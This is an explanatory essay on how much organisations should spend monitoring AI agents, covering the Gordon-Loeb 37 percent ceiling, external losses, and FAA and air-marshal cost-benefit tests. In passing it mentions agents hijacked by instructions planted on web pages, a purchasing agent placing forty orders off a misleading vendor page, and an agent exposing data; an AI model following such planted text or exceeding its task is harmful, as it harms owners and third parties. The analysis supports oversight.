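# How much monitoring spending is justified relative to the value at risk

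## What a monitoring budget is compared with

Organisations that run AI agents have to decide how much to spend on monitoring them. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases, with little or no human approval of each step. Airlines, nuclear operators, banks and clinical trial sponsors faced the same kind of decision long before, and they used different rules to set their spending. It is not obvious that any of those rules suits software that can act on other people's accounts and computers.

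An agent's operator knows fairly well what the agent costs to run. Providers usually bill by the token, a unit of text a few characters long, and the bills can be large. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, the company's heaviest users each use that amount in a day. At $7,000 a day, one person's agents cost $1 million in under five months.

The possible damage is much harder to estimate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that an agent works out its steps as it goes, so nobody can list all the possible action sequences or failures in advance. Some of those failures are costly or irreversible. Testing before release catches some failures, but most operators can't afford to test long action sequences thoroughly.

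Monitoring an agent also costs money. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank that uses agents to sign up new clients. The bank has to store a record of the agents' actions, pay for computing to scan it for trouble, and employ people who know enough about lending rules to judge what the scan finds. Srikumar and Nguyen write that companies currently decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, when they should base the decision on risk. They cite no survey for this, but the claim is plausible because the bank already has a figure for its engineering budget but not for the risk.

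### The terms

*Monitoring cost* means everything an organisation spends on watching an activity and acting on what it sees, including staff, computing, delay and false alarms. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), a founding paper on how owners control managers, also defined monitoring broadly, counting budget restrictions and operating rules along with observation. A narrower count can mislead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts its *monitoring overhead*, the computing a monitor uses as a percentage of the computing it watches, at roughly 20 percent. That figure leaves out the time lost when the company paused research workloads while it tightened its safeguards. Time is also lost whenever an agent has to stop and wait for a person. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight can reduce an agent's ability to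 work alone, which is what makes it worth having.

*Exposure* is the total loss that could occur if the activity goes wrong, whoever bears it. *Expected loss* is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability over a period such as a year, before any monitoring. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) calculate it as *v* × *t* × λ, where *t* is the probability of an attack, *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds, and λ is the loss if it does. If a firm has a 50% chance of being attacked, the attack has a 20% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $1 million. Governments convert deaths into money using the *value of a statistical life*, the amount they will spend to prevent one expected death. They infer this amount from what people pay for small reductions in risk.

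For agents, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, multiply probability and exposure by two more factors: how much the agent can change without a human, and how many further steps follow from an error before somebody notices it. They illustrate the second with a purchasing agent that acts on a misleading vendor page and places forty orders before anyone looks, where a clerk who misread the page would have placed one. The formula is a useful reminder that an operator can cut expected loss by narrowing what the agent may do, without making it more accurate. The book describes the formula as a conceptual model and says that nobody has measured the harm per unreviewed action in a real deployment, so it cannot yet be used to calculate expected loss.

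A monitor's *detection rate* is the share of harmful events that it catches in time to prevent the harm. *Residual loss* is the expected loss that remains after monitoring. Jensen and Meckling coined the phrase for what owners still lose when managers make decisions the owners would not have wanted, and they thought some such loss was generally unavoidable. *Marginal benefit* is the expected loss that the next dollar of monitoring prevents. *Third-party harm*, which economists call an externality, is loss to people who are neither part of the organisation nor its customers.

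### Three denominators

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year running agents and $100,000 a year monitoring them. Each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would cause $500 million of damage, so the expected loss is $500,000 a year. Whether the monitoring budget is large depends on the comparison, since it is 10% of the running cost, 20% of the expected loss, and 0.02% of the damage an accident would cause.

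| Compared with | Amount | Monitoring budget as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost of the activity | $1 million | 10% |
| Exposure | $500 million | 0.02% |
| Expected loss per year | $500,000 | 20% |

The first row puts monitoring at a tenth of the project's cost, which a finance director may see as spending that produces nothing. Someone who might suffer the accident is more likely to look at the second row, where the figure is 0.02 percent. They can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the budget, because they are comparing it with different amounts.

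Running cost is the easiest denominator to obtain, but it has the weakest connection with danger. If the price of computing fell by 90 percent, the cost of running the same agents on the same work would fall from $1 million to $100,000. The same monitoring budget would then be 100 percent of running cost instead of 10 percent, although the chance and size of an accident would not have changed. The comparison does help the operator judge whether the activity is still worth running after paying for monitoring, but it doesn't show how much monitoring the danger justifies.

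Exposure has the opposite fault, because it reflects the size of a possible accident but not its probability. A second company that also has $500 million of exposure, but only a one-in-a-million chance of an accident each year, has an expected annual loss of $500. A monitoring budget of $100,000 is 0.02 percent of exposure for both companies, but it is 200 times the second company's expected annual loss.

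Economists mostly prefer to compare the budget with expected loss, because it accounts for both the size of a loss and its probability. The best-known result in the field, Gordon and Loeb's finding that under their assumptions a firm should spend at most about 37 percent, is a percentage of expected loss. But this comparison depends on the probability of an accident, which is the number the operator knows least about. The $100,000 budget is 2 percent of the expected loss if the true chance of the accident is 1 in 100, but 200 percent if it is 1 in 10,000. An operator with no record of past accidents may have no good way to choose between those probabilities.

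For monitoring budgets, the relevant meaning of "value at risk" is the ordinary one, the amount that could be lost, or exposure. In finance, the phrase means a quantile of the distribution of losses. For example, a one-year value at risk of $10 million at the 99 percent level means that there is a 99 percent chance of losing no more than $10 million over the year. The company in the example above loses nothing in 999 years out of 1,000, so its value at risk at the 99 percent level is zero, although its exposure is $500 million. A budget set as a share of the finance measure would also be zero. Rare and very large losses are the main worry with agents, and a quantile at the usual levels can miss them entirely.

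### Average and marginal

Even with a good denominator, the ratio of budget to expected loss doesn't measure how much of the loss the budget prevents. Suppose the company in the example bought its monitoring in three steps: an automatic scan of everything the agents do, then a second, more expensive scan of anything odd, then a person to re-read what both scans had passed.

| Step | Cost | Detection rate reached | Expected loss prevented by this step |
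|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | $40,000 | 50% | $250,000 |
| Second scan | $30,000 | 58% | $40,000 |
| Human re-reading | $30,000 | 60% | $10,000 |

The budget costs $100,000, prevents $300,000 of expected loss and leaves a residual loss of $200,000. On average, each dollar prevents three dollars of loss, but the last $30,000 prevents only $10,000, so the company would do better to stop at $70,000. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to Gordon and Loeb's model, advises firms to consider spending in increments, asking whether another $1 million will reduce the expected loss by more than $1 million, regardless of the average return on what they have already spent.

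The standard example of a wide gap between average and marginal cost comes from medicine. *Cost-effectiveness analysis* (Baker, 1999) works through a 1975 article by Neuhauser and Lewicki on a cheap test for colon cancer that detects blood in the stool. The American Cancer Society was then recommending six tests per person. One test finds 11 out of 12 cancers, so among 10,000 people, 72 of whom have cancer, the first round finds 66 cases at $1,175 each. Six rounds find practically all 72, at an average of $2,441 each. The sixth round alone costs $12,494 and finds about 0.0003 of a case, or about $47 million per cancer detected.

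That last figure depends on the assumption that the tests are independent, so that a cancer missed five times is as likely as any other to show up on the sixth. If some tumours bleed only now and then, the early tests will miss more of them, more will be left for the sixth to detect, and its cost per case will be far lower. Burrows, in *The Sixth Stool Guaiac Test*, rejects the number outright and calls it the "$47 million that never was". But an extra case already costs much more than the average by the second test, at $5,492 against an average of $1,507 over the first two.

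Spending more on human review can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares ways of deciding which actions of a coding agent to send to a person for approval. Reviewers tire and start approving actions without proper scrutiny, so safety rises with the share of actions sent for review up to a point and then falls. People also disagree about which actions are dangerous. On 125 actions labelled by hand for risk, agreement between the labellers was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so any detection rate measured against their labels will be rough.

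When attention is scarce, monitoring one thing also leaves less attention for others. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) notes that a code reviewer who re-checks a reliable module has less time for the fragile one. A dollar of monitoring may therefore prevent some loss and still be badly spent, because it would have prevented more elsewhere.

### Who bears the loss

The analysis so far treats the $500 million as a single sum, regardless of whose money it is. This is roughly right for owners guarding their own property. A warehouse owner who hires a night watchman pays the watchman and also suffers the thefts, so the owner bears the consequences of spending too little or too much. Gordon and Loeb's model describes this situation. Their λ is the firm's own estimate of its monetary loss, and they say the model does not cover public assets or catastrophic losses.

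In most of the industries with the longest experience of monitoring, unlike in the warehouse, failures harm people other than the operator. An air crash kills passengers, who are customers of the airline and chose to fly but had no means of inspecting the engines. A reactor accident harms people who live nearby, many of whom have no dealings with the operator. Weak controls at a bank can cost depositors their savings. They also hurt the victims of frauds and other crimes whose proceeds pass through the bank, and those victims may never have been its customers. A badly run clinical trial can injure the participants, and it can injure future patients if false data lead a regulator to approve a drug that does not work or reject one that does.

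AI agents often harm their owners, but they also act on systems that belong to other people. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of agents that use online accounts on a person's behalf, lists privacy leaks, fraud, extra load on systems and security holes among the costs that fall on platforms and third parties. In the model, these costs fall as the agent's provider invests more, but each additional investment reduces them by less, and they never reach zero. Srikumar and Nguyen mention a case from March 2026 in which an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours, so a single failure caused losses for both the agent's owner and other people.

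How the loss is split between the company and outsiders can change the decision to buy monitoring, even if the agents, the accident and the monitor stay the same. Suppose the company would bear $50 million of the $500 million loss in the example, and outsiders $450 million. The *external-loss ratio*, γ, is the outsiders' loss divided by the operator's, here 9. The company's own expected loss is now $50,000 a year. The first scan cost $40,000 and prevented $250,000 of loss in all, but it saves the company itself only $25,000. A company that counted only its own losses would not buy even the first scan, and by its own accounts it would be right.

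An operator or a regulator can follow one of five rules. Under the cost-benefit rule, the operator keeps spending until the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss. Under the disproportion rule, the operator must spend past that point and may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is far greater than its benefit. British law calls this test gross disproportion. Under the fixed-share rule, the monitoring budget is a percentage of the activity's own cost. Under the targeting rule, the operator puts each hour of checking where it will prevent the most harm, and checks the rest lightly or not at all. Under the liability rule, whoever causes harm pays for all of it, including harm to outsiders, and chooses their own monitoring budget.

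## The cost-benefit view: stop when the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss

The argument for the cost-benefit rule is that money spent on monitoring has other uses. The company in the earlier example spent its last $30,000 to prevent only $10,000 of loss, and would have been better off keeping that money or using it to fix whatever makes accidents likely. The rule doesn't favour small budgets either, because stopping too early also loses money. A company that refuses a $40,000 scan that would prevent $250,000 of loss gives up $210,000.

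To apply the rule, an operator has to know how fast the expected loss falls as spending rises. The standard model of this relationship, which Gordon and Loeb published in 2002, is also the source of the 37 percent figure.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

The model covers one firm protecting one set of information over one period. The firm's vulnerability, *v*, is again the probability that an attack succeeds. *L* is the product of the other two factors, the probability of an attack and the loss if it succeeds, so the expected loss is *vL*. The firm then spends a further *z* dollars. A breach function, *S*(*z*, *v*), gives the probability that an attack still succeeds after this spending, and the expected loss falls to *S*(*z*, *v*)*L*.

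Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, restate what Gordon and Loeb required of this function. A system that nobody can breach stays that way, and spending nothing changes nothing. Every extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. The firm's net benefit is the loss it prevents minus what it spends:

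(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*))*L* − *z*

This is largest at the level of spending *z*\* where

−*S<sub>z</sub>*(*z*\*, *v*)*L* = 1

Here *S<sub>z</sub>* is the change in breach probability per extra dollar, so the left side is the expected loss the next dollar prevents, and the right side is that dollar.

In this model, *z* is new spending on top of existing protection. Suppose a firm has already spent $150,000 and cut its expected loss from $500,000 to $200,000. If it now enters $200,000 as its expected loss, it can use the result to decide how much more to spend, but not to judge whether the first $150,000 was too much.

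Gordon and Loeb worked with two formulas for the breach function, *v*/(*αz* + 1)<sup>*β*</sup> and *v*<sup>*αz*+1</sup>, in which *α* and *β* measure how productive the spending is. They found that it is not always best to spend the most on the most vulnerable information. *Investing in Cybersecurity* illustrates this with an invented maker of household appliances and assumes that spending works better where vulnerability is higher. The company spends $4 million protecting a $100 million database that has a 20 percent chance of a breach, and so an expected loss of $20 million. Another $100 million database has an 80 percent chance of a breach and an expected loss of $80 million. The company spends only $3 million protecting it, because the first $3 million removes about 98 percent of the risk.

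### Where the 37 percent comes from

Gordon and Loeb's other finding was that, with either formula, the best budget never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. That is about 37 percent. The result is easiest to derive when every dollar removes the same percentage of whatever loss remains. Let *E* be the expected loss before monitoring, and suppose that spending *z* reduces it to *E*·exp(−*kz*), where a larger *k* means a more effective monitor. (The second of the two formulas takes this form for any given *v*.) The operator wants to minimise the total of spending and remaining loss:

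*z* + *E*·exp(−*kz*)

The next dollar prevents *kE*·exp(−*kz*) of loss. Setting this equal to one dollar gives

*z*\* = ln(*kE*)/*k*

At zero spending the next dollar prevents *kE*, so *kE* is the loss prevented by the first dollar. If it is less than $1, the operator should buy no monitoring at all. Otherwise, the best budget as a share of expected loss is

*z*\*/*E* = ln(*kE*)/(*kE*)

This share is zero when *kE* is 1. It rises to a maximum of 1/e when *kE* equals e, and then falls back towards zero. For an operator with an expected loss of $500,000 a year, the formula gives these budgets:

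| Loss prevented by the first dollar | Best budget | Share of expected loss | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $0 | 0% | $500,000 |
| $1.50 | $135,000 | 27% | $333,000 |
| $2.72 | $184,000 | 37% | $184,000 |
| $10.00 | $115,000 | 23% | $50,000 |
| $100.00 | $23,000 | 5% | $5,000 |

Only a moderately effective monitor justifies a budget near the ceiling, because a very good one removes most of the loss cheaply and a very poor one is not worth buying. An operator who treated 37 percent as a target would spend $184,000 on the monitor in the last row, eight times too much.

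The ceiling is also a share of expected loss, not of exposure. For the company in the earlier example, it is $184,000, whereas 37 percent of the exposure would be $184 million. *Gordon-Loeb Model for Investing in Information Security* (2007), from the Robert H. Smith School of Business at Gordon and Loeb's own university, correctly recommends spending only a small fraction of the expected loss. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) mistakenly introduces the bound as a share of the information's total value, although its proofs use expected loss.

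### Curves that break the ceiling

Gordon and Loeb proved the bound only for their two formulas. They left open whether it held for every breach function that met their conditions, and Willemson showed that it does not. The counterexample is the function *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *b* is the amount of money that removes the threat completely and *k* now controls the shape of the curve. As *k* falls towards 2, the best budget can approach 50 percent of the expected loss. For *k* close to 2, if the expected loss and the cost of removing the threat are both $500,000, the firm should spend almost $250,000, which leaves an expected loss of about $125,000.

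Gordon and Loeb had assumed that no amount of spending reduces the risk to zero. Willemson therefore reshaped the far end of the curve to satisfy that condition too, which left the best budget unchanged. If the curve's second derivative doesn't have to be continuous, *k* can fall towards 1 and the best budget can approach 100 percent of the expected loss. At that extreme, every dollar prevents the same amount of loss until none is left. If $450,000 removes an expected loss of $500,000 at a steady rate, each dollar prevents about $1.11 of loss, and the firm should spend the whole $450,000.

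Lelarge, in *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012), and the mathematician Baryshnikov independently proved that the 37 percent bound holds for any breach function that is log-convex. In a log-convex function, each extra dollar removes no larger a *percentage* of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Gordon and Loeb had required only that each dollar remove a smaller *amount*. Suppose successive payments of $50,000 cut an expected loss from $500,000 to $300,000, then to $150,000, then to $50,000. The amounts removed shrink from $200,000 to $150,000 to $100,000, so the curve meets Gordon and Loeb's condition, but the percentages grow from 40 to 50 to 67, so it is not log-convex.

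Lelarge's proof is short. Let *R* be the expected loss that remains at the best budget. At that point the next dollar removes exactly one dollar of loss, so the logarithm of the loss is falling at a rate of 1/*R*. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so following the tangent back to zero spending gives

ln *E* ≥ ln *R* + *z*\*/*R*

This rearranges to

*z*\*/*E* ≤ (*z*\*/*R*)·exp(−*z*\*/*R*)

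The right side has the form *u*·exp(−*u*), which is never more than 1/e.

Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity in practice. If two protections work independently and each lets through 20 percent of attacks, together they let through 4 percent. A sensible buyer starts with the protection that removes the largest percentage of the risk per dollar, then buys the next best, so the percentage removed per dollar keeps falling. This still holds when monitors tend to miss the same events, because the second one then removes an even smaller percentage. It can fail when protections work only in combination. For example, a stored record of what an agent did and a reviewer to read it each prevent nothing without the other.

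A large fixed cost causes the same problem. Suppose the company with an expected loss of $500,000 needs a team on duty day and night to stop an agent in time. The smallest such team costs $250,000 a year and prevents 80 percent of the loss, or $400,000. Spending any less prevents no loss, so the curve is far from log-convex. The team is worth hiring, although it costs 50 percent of the expected loss. An operator who considered one dollar at a time would never hire it, because the first dollar prevents no loss. With costs like these, the operator has to compare whole packages of monitoring and choose the one with the largest net benefit.

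Gordon and Loeb's analysis has no fixed costs, as a note in *Investing in Cybersecurity* confirms. Ebel and Mitra, in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (2023), list large fixed costs among the questions that still need work. A small fixed cost brings the best budget only slightly closer to the 37 percent ceiling. If the very effective monitor in the table cost $10,000 to switch on, its best budget would rise from $23,000 to $33,000, still only 7 percent of the expected loss. This example also shows that the budget can stay under the ceiling without log-convexity, which Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues describe as necessary for the 37 percent result in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (2021). Log-convexity does guarantee the ceiling, so an operator who can't assume it has to check that the budget stays below 37 percent.

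### When outsiders bear part of the loss

The 2002 model counts only the firm's own losses. In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with Lucyshyn and Zhou, added everyone else's in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. The change to the mathematics is small. If outsiders lose γ dollars for every dollar the firm loses, the total loss is (1 + γ) times the firm's own, and the best budget for society as a whole is at most 1/e of that total. As a share of the firm's own expected loss, the ceiling is

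(1 + γ)/e

It passes 100 percent once γ exceeds e − 1, or about 1.72, and the right amount of monitoring can then cost more than the firm itself expects to lose.

Their worked example uses the first of the two breach formulas, with *v* = 0.64, *α* = 0.00001 and *β* = 1. The firm's own loss is $400,000, so its expected loss is $256,000. Spending *z* divides that expected loss by 1 + *z*/100,000, and the next dollar prevents exactly a dollar when

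(1 + *z*/100,000)² = 2.56

The firm should therefore spend $60,000 if it counts only its own losses. If outsiders lose as much as the firm does, γ is 1, the right side doubles to 5.12, and the best budget is $126,274. A firm that considers only itself spends $66,274 too little, a shortfall of about 52 percent. (One figure in the paper's own subtraction is a misprint.)

Spending the missing $66,274 would prevent about $93,700 of loss, so it is justified overall. But the firm would get only half of that benefit, about $46,900, and would end up $19,400 worse off. It has no financial reason to spend the money unless something else, such as legal liability, makes it pay for the outsiders' losses.

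Other values of γ in the same formula show how far the ceiling can be from the best budget:

| Outsiders' loss per dollar of the firm's loss (γ) | Ceiling, as a share of the firm's own expected loss | Best budget in the example | The same, as a share of the firm's own expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | $60,000 | 23% |
| 1 | 74% | $126,000 | 49% |
| 1.72 | 100% | $164,000 | 64% |
| 9 | 368% | $406,000 | 159% |

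When γ is 1.72, the ceiling reaches 100 percent of the firm's own expected loss, but the best budget in this example is only 64 percent. The best budget doesn't pass 100 percent until outsiders lose about four times as much as the firm. Krutilla and colleagues report that the 2015 paper and a later review by Farrow and Szanton both describe the 1.72 threshold as likely to matter in practice. That judgement concerns breaches of company data, and γ could be quite different for other kinds of accident.

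γ may also depend on what other firms do. Lelarge studied networks in which one infected computer can infect others, so each owner's protection also benefits everybody else. Owners in the model always spend less than would be best for the network as a whole. In some versions, an owner's reason to buy protection weakens as more of the others buy it, because the neighbours' spending has already removed much of the danger.

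### What the one-period model leaves out

Gordon and Loeb treat the probability of an attack as fixed, but a real attacker can give up or try harder. Ebel and Mitra model an attacker who sees how well the defender has protected the system and then decides how many attempts to pay for. In one of their examples, a successful attack is worth $70,000 to the attacker and each attempt costs $3,500. If the defender reduces each attempt's chance of success below about 4.9 percent, the first attempt isn't worth its cost, and the attacker doesn't attack.

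A threshold of this kind changes the best budget substantially. Depending on the starting vulnerability, the defender should spend enough to deter every attack, spend a moderate amount, or spend nothing, and a small change in vulnerability can switch the best choice from one to another. The best budget can approach the full loss from a breach, far above 37 percent, even though the model's breach function is log-convex. Spending is valuable here because it deters attackers as well as stopping attempts. For AI agents, this deterrence applies when somebody tries to hijack one, for example by planting instructions on a web page, but it doesn't reduce an agent's ordinary mistakes.

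The best level of protection is also higher when equipment lasts more than a year. Krutilla and colleagues extend the one-period model to an unlimited number of periods, over which the firm's security system slowly wears out. The firm adds to the system until the next dollar invested prevents just enough loss each year to cover wear and the return that dollar could have earned elsewhere. If wear is 20 percent a year and the return is 5 percent, the firm from the 2015 example, with its expected loss of $256,000 a year, should own a system worth $220,000. That system costs $55,000 a year and reduces the expected loss to $80,000. In the one-period model, the firm would spend $60,000 a year and expect to lose $160,000.

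An operator should therefore compare a monitor's yearly cost, rather than its setup cost, with the yearly expected loss. The $220,000 system's yearly cost is about 21 percent of that loss, below the 37 percent ceiling. The system would look far too expensive if the operator used the cost of building it, which is 86 percent of one year's expected loss.

The best level of spending also changes over time, because attacks tend to come in bursts. In Callegaro and colleagues' model, each attack makes further attacks more likely for a while, as happens after criminals discover a new weakness. The firm can raise its spending as soon as an attack arrives and lower it when attacks subside. In their simulations, this did significantly better than a fixed level of spending or a plan that ignored the bursts. An operator could do something similar with agents by keeping reviewers in reserve and calling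 on them after the first incident. But the model assumes that the size of each loss doesn't depend on the burst, which the researchers acknowledge is often untrue.

Some protection comes only in steps. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) examines a plan by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry to give companies security ratings of three, four or five stars. Spending that falls short of the next threshold earns no extra star, so the original model's smooth curve no longer describes the choice. In the paper's simulations, generous subsidies for the three-star level could leave companies stuck there, because the step to four stars then looked expensive by comparison. A regulator that set tiers for monitoring agents could run into the same problem.

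Expected loss may also understate what an accident costs. A certain loss of $500,000 a year and a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of losing $500 million have the same expected value, so the Gordon-Loeb model treats them alike, but most organisations would pay more to avoid the second. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of companies deploying AI, therefore describes expected loss as a lower bound on the security cost for a risk-averse organisation. The model also lets the company choose how widely to deploy the AI. When breaches are severe enough and the company is poorly prepared, its best choice is not to deploy at all. The Gordon-Loeb model leaves out this choice, so an operator who relies on it should also check whether running fewer agents would be cheaper than monitoring them all.

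### The evidence for the curve

The ceiling depends on the shape of the breach function, and there is little evidence about that shape. Willemson wrote in 2006 that there was no reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's formulas matched any real situation. Under the formula *v*<sup>*αz*+1</sup>, if an attack is certain to succeed before any money is spent, no amount of spending makes it less likely to succeed. Willemson argues in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2010) that this cannot describe a real threat.

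Yet that is the formula with some supporting data. Tanaka and Matsuura compared the two using Japanese data on email viruses and found that this one fitted better. Willemson calls the evidence "rather remote" because the comparison left out every other formula and several different curves could have produced the same result. The Robert H. Smith School of Business describes the model as at least partially confirmed in several settings. *Investing in Cybersecurity* cites as one such confirmation a study that found spending does not always rise with vulnerability. That supports one of the model's predictions, but it doesn't show that the best budget is under 37 percent. Krutilla and colleagues cite Farrow and Szanton's conclusion that the curve's shape is an empirical question, and that many plausible curves would put the best budget above the ceiling.

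This weakness affects the ceiling more than the cost-benefit rule. To apply the rule, an operator can test one monitor at two or three levels of spending, see how much more it catches each time, and decide whether the last increase was worthwhile. This requires a few points on the curve and an estimate of the expected loss. The 37 percent ceiling is reliable only if the operator knows something about the rest of the curve, although its appeal is that it seems to require only the expected loss.

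### A third of expected harm for AI agents

Darapaneni and colleagues apply the ceiling to AI agents. They write that the budget, including human review, automatic cut-offs and the systems that record what agents do, should not exceed a third of the expected harm from all the agent's actions combined. They call spending more than that "over-insuring".

A limit of one third of the expected loss is slightly too low even if the model is right, because the model's limit is 1/e, or nearly 37 percent. In the simple case above, the best budget is more than a third of the expected loss when the first dollar of monitoring prevents between $1.86 and $4.54 of loss. For an expected loss of $500,000, the two limits differ by about $17,000.

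It matters much more whose harm the operator counts. Elsewhere in the book, Darapaneni and colleagues note that an agent's purchase affects the vendor, the vendor's rivals and perhaps the workers who use the product, and they add up the harm to everyone affected. Their limit makes sense if "expected harm" means that total. But they don't repeat this in the passage about budgets, and a company will usually find its own losses easier to estimate than other people's. In the earlier example, a third of the company's own expected loss is about $17,000, which would rule out the $40,000 scan as over-insurance, while a third of everyone's expected loss is about $167,000, which would easily allow it.

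The limit also depends on each additional dollar removing a smaller percentage of the remaining expected harm than the last. Darapaneni and colleagues' formula for expected harm multiplies several factors together, and the limit still applies if spending on each factor meets this condition. Fixed costs are a bigger concern. Recording every action, connecting a cut-off to every tool the agent uses and keeping trained reviewers available may all cost a good deal before they prevent any harm. A small operator could easily find that the cheapest monitoring that works costs more than a third of its expected harm and is still worth buying.

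The operator also has to know the expected harm before it can calculate a third of that figure. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that an organisation that cannot reconstruct what its agents did cannot tell what its controls are worth. But the records needed for this are part of the budget that the limit is supposed to control, so the operator has to pay for at least some of them before it can calculate the limit. The Gordon-Loeb model includes no benefit from what the operator learns from these records.

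## How aviation applies cost-benefit tests

Most of the people who die in air crashes are passengers, and an airline that counted only its own losses would leave out some of the passengers' losses. In the United States, the federal government therefore weighs the costs and benefits. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, has to determine that a rule's benefits justify its costs before adopting it. Preventing deaths is usually most of the benefit, so the FAA needs a dollar value for each death prevented.

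### The price of a death

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the value of preventing one expected death, currently $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The department set out its method in 2013 and updates the figure for inflation and growth in real incomes. The 2012 value was $9.1 million.

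The FAA estimates a rule's benefits from past accidents. It works out the average yearly deaths, injuries and damage, estimates what share of them had causes that the rule addresses, and multiplies by the probability that the rule would have prevented them. Suppose one type of accident kills 20 people a year, and a rule addresses the causes of half those deaths and has a 50% chance of preventing each one. It would prevent about five deaths a year, worth $71 million, and the FAA would compare that with the cost of complying.

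### Safety management systems

A safety management system is a company's formal procedure for finding hazards, reducing the risks and checking that the fixes work. For example, if several pilots report that landings at one airport have become harder, their managers can see the pattern and warn the airport. In 2015 the FAA required airlines to have these systems, and in 2024 it extended the requirement to charter operators, air-tour companies and aircraft manufacturers.

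For airlines, the FAA's rule *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015) identified 123 accidents over ten years whose causes a safety management system could have mitigated. It put the present value of benefits over the next ten years at between $104.9 million and $241.9 million, and the costs at $135.1 million. The net result was therefore between a loss of $30 million and a gain of $107 million. This range is too favourable because it counts the benefits of fixing the hazards that airlines find but not the costs of fixing them. The FAA had to issue the rule regardless of the result, because Congress had ordered it in 2010.

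The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) estimated that the extension would cost $47.4 million a year, again without the cost of fixes, but this time it gave no figure for deaths averted or net benefit. From 2015 to 2019, charter and commuter operators had 215 accidents and 121 deaths, and air tours had 33 accidents and 16 deaths. The agency judged that safety management could have mitigated 39 of these accidents, along with 11 that it linked to design or production, but it did not know the probability that a system would actually have prevented them. It acknowledged a lack of studies showing lower accident rates under these systems, and it described the evidence from companies that had adopted them voluntarily as anecdotal.

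Dividing the rule's cost by the value of a statistical life still gives the number of deaths it would have to prevent to pay for itself. The FAA's costs are in 2022 dollars, for which the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life is $12.5 million.

| Group | Cost per year | Deaths the rule must prevent per year | Average deaths per year, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter and commuter operators | $35.3 million | 2.8 | 24 |
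| Air tours | $7.1 million | 0.6 | 3 |
| Manufacturers | $4.9 million | 0.4 | No comparable figure |

The rule pays for itself among charter operators if it prevents about one in nine charter deaths. Preventing injuries and aircraft damage would lower that threshold, and the cost of fixes would raise it. One charter company told the FAA that some of its fixes had cost nothing, while others had cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. An air ambulance operator said its experience so far suggested costs three times the FAA's estimate, but the agency replied that the operator had given no details to check. If every charter operator's costs were three times the estimate, the rule would have to prevent more than a third of charter deaths.

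The FAA also considered exempting charter companies that use only one pilot in command, which would have saved $3 million a year. Including them would be justified if the rule prevented about 1.2 deaths at these companies every five years. In its five years of data, the agency had found one accident at these companies that the rule might have prevented, and there was at least one more in later data. The case for including the smallest companies is therefore much weaker than the case for the rule as a whole. The FAA included them but excused certain single-pilot operators from some of the requirements.

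### How many attacks a security measure must stop

Hijackings of the kind that took place on September 11, 2001 are too rare for anyone to calculate a yearly average in this way. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, therefore ran the calculation backwards. They estimated a measure's yearly cost, *C*, the loss from a successful attack, *L*, and the share of the risk that the measure removes, Δ*R*. The measure breaks even when the number of attacks per year is

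*C*/(*L* × Δ*R*)

A decision-maker then has to judge only whether attacks are likely to be more frequent than that.

The US air marshal service puts armed officers on some flights. Stewart and Mueller put its cost at $1.2 billion a year, of which $250 million was revenue that airlines lost by giving marshals free seats. They took the loss from one aircraft flown into a major building to be $50 billion, within a plausible range of $10 billion to $100 billion. To estimate the risk reduction, they gave every other layer of security, from passport checks to cockpit doors, a probability of stopping a hijacking. Together these layers stopped 93 percent of attempts. Marshals would stop almost any hijacking on their own flights, but they would be on only about 10 percent of the flights that hijackers chose. Adding them raised the total by 0.6 of a percentage point, which Stewart and Mueller rounded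 up to 1. The marshals therefore break even at

$1.2 billion/($50 billion × 0.01) = 2.4 attacks a year

Without the rounding, the answer is about four attempts, most of which the other layers would defeat. If we count only attacks that would get past every other layer, the marshals stop one in ten and break even at roughly one such attack every four years. That rate is less startling, but still far higher than the United States has experienced.

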